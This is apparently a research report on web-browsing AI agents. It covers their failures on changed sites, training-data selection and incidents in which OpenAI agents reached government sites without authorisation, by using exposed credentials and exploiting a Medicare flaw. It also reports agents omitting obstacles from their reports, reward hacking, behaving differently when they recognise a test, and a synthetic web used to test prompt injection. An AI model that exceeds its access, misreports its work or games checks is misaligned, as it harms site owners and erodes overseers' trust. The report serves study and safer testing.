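Agents still often fail when a page changes. On the altered websites Yin and colleagues built, each agent failed nearly half the tasks it had solved on the original sites. People adapted with practice, and when they repeated a task, their pass rate was only 5.7 points lower than normal.

Live sites are even harder. *WebFovea* (2026) lists human-checked results from WebRetriever, a test of 1,550 tasks on 800 live websites. An agent based on Kimi K3, a leading open model of 2026, succeeded on 28%, while two agents based on the older GPT-4o succeeded on 11% and 9%.

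The choice of training data can narrow the gap a little. Pesaran Zadeh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *WEASEL*, trained agents by imitation on recordings from one collection of websites, then tested them on other sites without further training. Their method keeps only some steps from each recording, chosen to maximise

score = sum of the steps' importance + λ × sum of the differences between each pair of steps

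A step's importance is the similarity between the user's goal and the text of the page. The difference between two steps is the difference between their pages or between the agent's responses, whichever is larger. The method starts with the best pair of steps, then repeatedly adds the step that raises the score most. Suppose λ = 1 and the method has already kept a page showing the address form and one other step. A second, nearly identical view of the form has an importance of 0.8, and its differences from the two kept steps total 0.2, so it would add 1.0 to the score. A page showing an invalid postcode has an importance of 0.7 and differences that total 0.7, so it would add 1.4, and the method keeps this page instead.

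The table gives success rates on the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite, none of whose sites supplied training data.

| Model | Untrained | All 52,000 steps | 10,000 random steps | 10,000 steps chosen by WEASEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.5% | 10.9% | 9.1% | 14.5% |
| Gemma3-4B | 6.7% | 9.1% | 8.5% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.4% | 17.7% | 16.5% | 21.2% |

Each gain over training on the full data amounts to about four to six tasks, so no single comparison is strong evidence. The results are more convincing together, because WEASEL's selection came first or tied for first with all three models on every benchmark reported. WEASEL also cut the training time for Qwen2.5 from 136 hours to 12, partly by removing irrelevant text from the pages.

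Even so, practice on the target sites seems to help more. The 3-billion-parameter model that Wei and colleagues trained by imitation on WebArena-Lite's own sites reached a 20.0% success rate, higher than Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues' larger Qwen2.5 model, although the two teams scored success differently. Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues measured only success, so their results do not show whether good conduct transfers to new sites. Selection by similarity to the goal might also discard cautious steps, such as checking the billing record, so a developer should keep safety examples separately.

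### Government websites in the United States and Australia

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted with US government sites in unexpected ways. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that the agents had accessed public information on two Securities and Exchange Commission sites and data from the Census Bureau. OpenAI found no sign that they had reached private information or altered any systems at the commission. Mint's article is headlined *OpenAI agents hacked US government websites*, but it describes the misconduct as what "appears to have been aggressive web browsing".

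In the Census case, an agent went beyond browsing and used login credentials it had found exposed online to get data, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI's AI agents crossed the line on US government websites*, which relays the Washington Post. OpenAI acknowledged the agent should not have done so, although the data were not sensitive. The shopping agent would make the same error if it found another customer's password on a public page and logged in with it.

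Transluce, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found more cases in public web archives. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes two crude hacking attempts, one on a US Department of Education site and one on Canada's national archive. Both failed, and the researchers found no case of agents obtaining non-public information. Some of the wider activity Transluce found cannot be clearly attributed to OpenAI.

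The most serious of these cases happened in Australia in June 2026, when an experimental OpenAI agent was researching how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in parts of Victoria. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful*, the agent could not get the figures by the normal route, found a flaw in the Medicare statistics service and opened internal files. It did not reach individual patient records. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI confirms that its models accessed Australian government sites without authorisation "during internal training and evaluation", and apologises for the access and the company's response. OpenAI did not tell the agency responsible until 10 September.

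The agents in the US cases had ordinary tasks. According to Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up*, they were often answering research questions, and some turned to other methods when the usual ones failed. OpenAI measured the same persistence in its simulated workplaces, but in these cases the barriers were on real sites.

Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, says OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI later released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the safety report quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of conduct, but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. For example, a user might read that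 the address is updated without learning that the site had rejected the first attempt.

On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over unsafe testing. According to Inc. Russia, the complaint cites at least 80 incidents, and OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety.

### Whether reinforcement learning caused the incidents

Reinforcement learning on web tasks is a plausible but undocumented cause of the behaviour on government sites. If a verifier rewards only the correct statistic, an agent earns no reward for reporting that the figure is unavailable, so training favours looking for a way round the barrier.

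The best evidence for this mechanism comes from another incident, the break-in at Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found evidence that training may have reinforced some of the behaviour behind the break-in. In one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit parts of their environment. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* adds that one model's cheating grew worse because cheating had worked in earlier runs.

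Training for persistence may have contributed too. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the blogger thezvi discusses a model that OpenAI trained to keep working alone for long periods. When the model reached the limits of its test environment, it sometimes tried to get past them.

| Event | Setting | Is reinforcement learning a documented cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive browsing of US government sites | Research tasks on the live web | No, only plausible |
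| Access to Medicare files in Australia | Research task during internal training and evaluation | No, only plausible |
| GPT-6.1 Astra exceeding its scope | Internal tests before release | No, only plausible |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Cybersecurity test | Partly, but the training was not on ordinary web tasks |

There are other possible explanations. General-purpose models show blind goal-directedness, which suggests that an agent could behave this way without any training on web tasks. Missing safeguards also mattered, because an agent without internet access could not have reached these sites. OpenAI has since restricted internet access and built more isolated test environments.

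Outside researchers may be able to settle the question. OpenAI has agreed to give four organisations access to its internal models and training data. One of them, METR, will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### Why tests miss these failures

Some failures are too rare for a test of ordinary size to catch reliably. If an agent misuses exposed passwords once in 100,000 attempts, a test of 10,000 attempts will probably miss it, but a service that handles a million attempts a day would have about ten cases daily. A search like that of Jones and colleagues can find such failures with less testing, but it cannot measure how often they will occur, so developers need both random samples and deliberate searches.

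A test meant to measure an agent's judgement can also fail to do so if the request spells out what the agent may touch, because the agent then only has to follow that text. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) studies unrequested actions by agents that write software. The review *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that removing the statement of what the agent may touch raised Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions from 0.0% to 17.1%. Real users seldom write such statements, so a web test that includes "do not change the billing address" in every request will make an agent look safer than it is.

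A model may behave better or worse when it recognises a test. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this recognition than its predecessor. In an OpenAI post summarised by RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (December 2026), models with higher scores for "metagaming", or reasoning about the test itself, obeyed warnings more often in real work than in similar tests. A recognisable test can therefore mislead a developer even if the model is not trying to look good.

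Test sites also differ from the live web in content. A copy of a shop has the pages its builders thought of, while real government sites had exposed credentials and flaws that their owners did not know about. Test runs are often shorter than real ones, too. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI changed a model's training after finding that it retained instructions less reliably in long runs.

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) traced 4.7% of recorded failures to broken tasks. Most of these tasks were on the live web, where agents ran into dead search engines or checks meant to block automated visitors. A test can also give agents access to the real web by mistake. In one cybersecurity exercise that OpenAI describes, the testers had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error let them connect. The name of the exercise's fictional target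 also happened to belong to a real website.

### A synthetic web for Chrome's agent

Google has tried to make its tests of auto browse, the agent in its Chrome browser, both realistic and safe. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes a synthetic web of thousands of simulated sites, including shops, social media feeds and recipe collections. Each run starts from the same clean state, and nothing the agent does can affect a real site.

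The main difficulty was keeping the agent from detecting the test. If all the simulated sites shared one test address, that address might reveal the test to an agent directed to YouTube, so Google's engineers have the agent request the real address. Software between the browser and the internet intercepts the request and returns the simulated site. Browsers normally block such interception as an attack, so the engineers set up the test browser to accept security certificates that the software creates.

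The sites also have to work, because an agent may recognise a page whose buttons do nothing. A person describes what a user should be able to do on each site, and AI agents build it. One agent writes a detailed specification, another writes the code, and several critics use the pages, report faults and check the repairs.

Google fully controls the pages, so it can test attacks that would be irresponsible on the live web. Engineers can plant instructions in visible text, images or the hidden labels that screen readers use, at any point in a task.

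A synthetic web covers only the situations that people or models have built into it. The Medicare agent used a flaw that nobody had planted. Developers can add known incidents to the simulation, for example by leaving a stranger's password on a public page and counting how often the agent uses it. They will still need to monitor the agent after release to find problems they did not anticipate.

### What training reduces and what persists

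The table draws on tests in browsers unless it names another setting.

| Kind of bad action | What training is known to reduce | What persists | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed or impossible actions | Imitation teaches the action format, and ORPO improved the choice of element on saved pages | Invalid actions among the failures of GPT-5.5 | Moderate, but mostly from success rates, not counts of the fault |
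| Degenerate actions | Imitation and TGPO cut redundant steps, and a penalty nearly eliminated repeated commands in a terminal | Scrolling loops, half-completed forms and premature answers | Moderate, with few counts before and after preference training |
| Reward hacking | Cheating on cybersecurity tests fell from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra after OpenAI penalised it in training | Calculator hacking, which recurred in later ChatGPT models | Strong that it persists, weak for any single remedy, and little of it from browsers |
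| Errors on unfamiliar pages | Varied training data and ORPO raised success on new sites | Large falls in success when a site changes | Strong for the falls, moderate for the remedies, and almost nothing on safety |
| Overreach | Newer safety training and written policies cut unauthorised transactions and messages in workplace software | Excessive deletions on desktops, and ways round access limits on live sites | Strong that it persists, moderate for the reduction, and unknown for preference learning alone |
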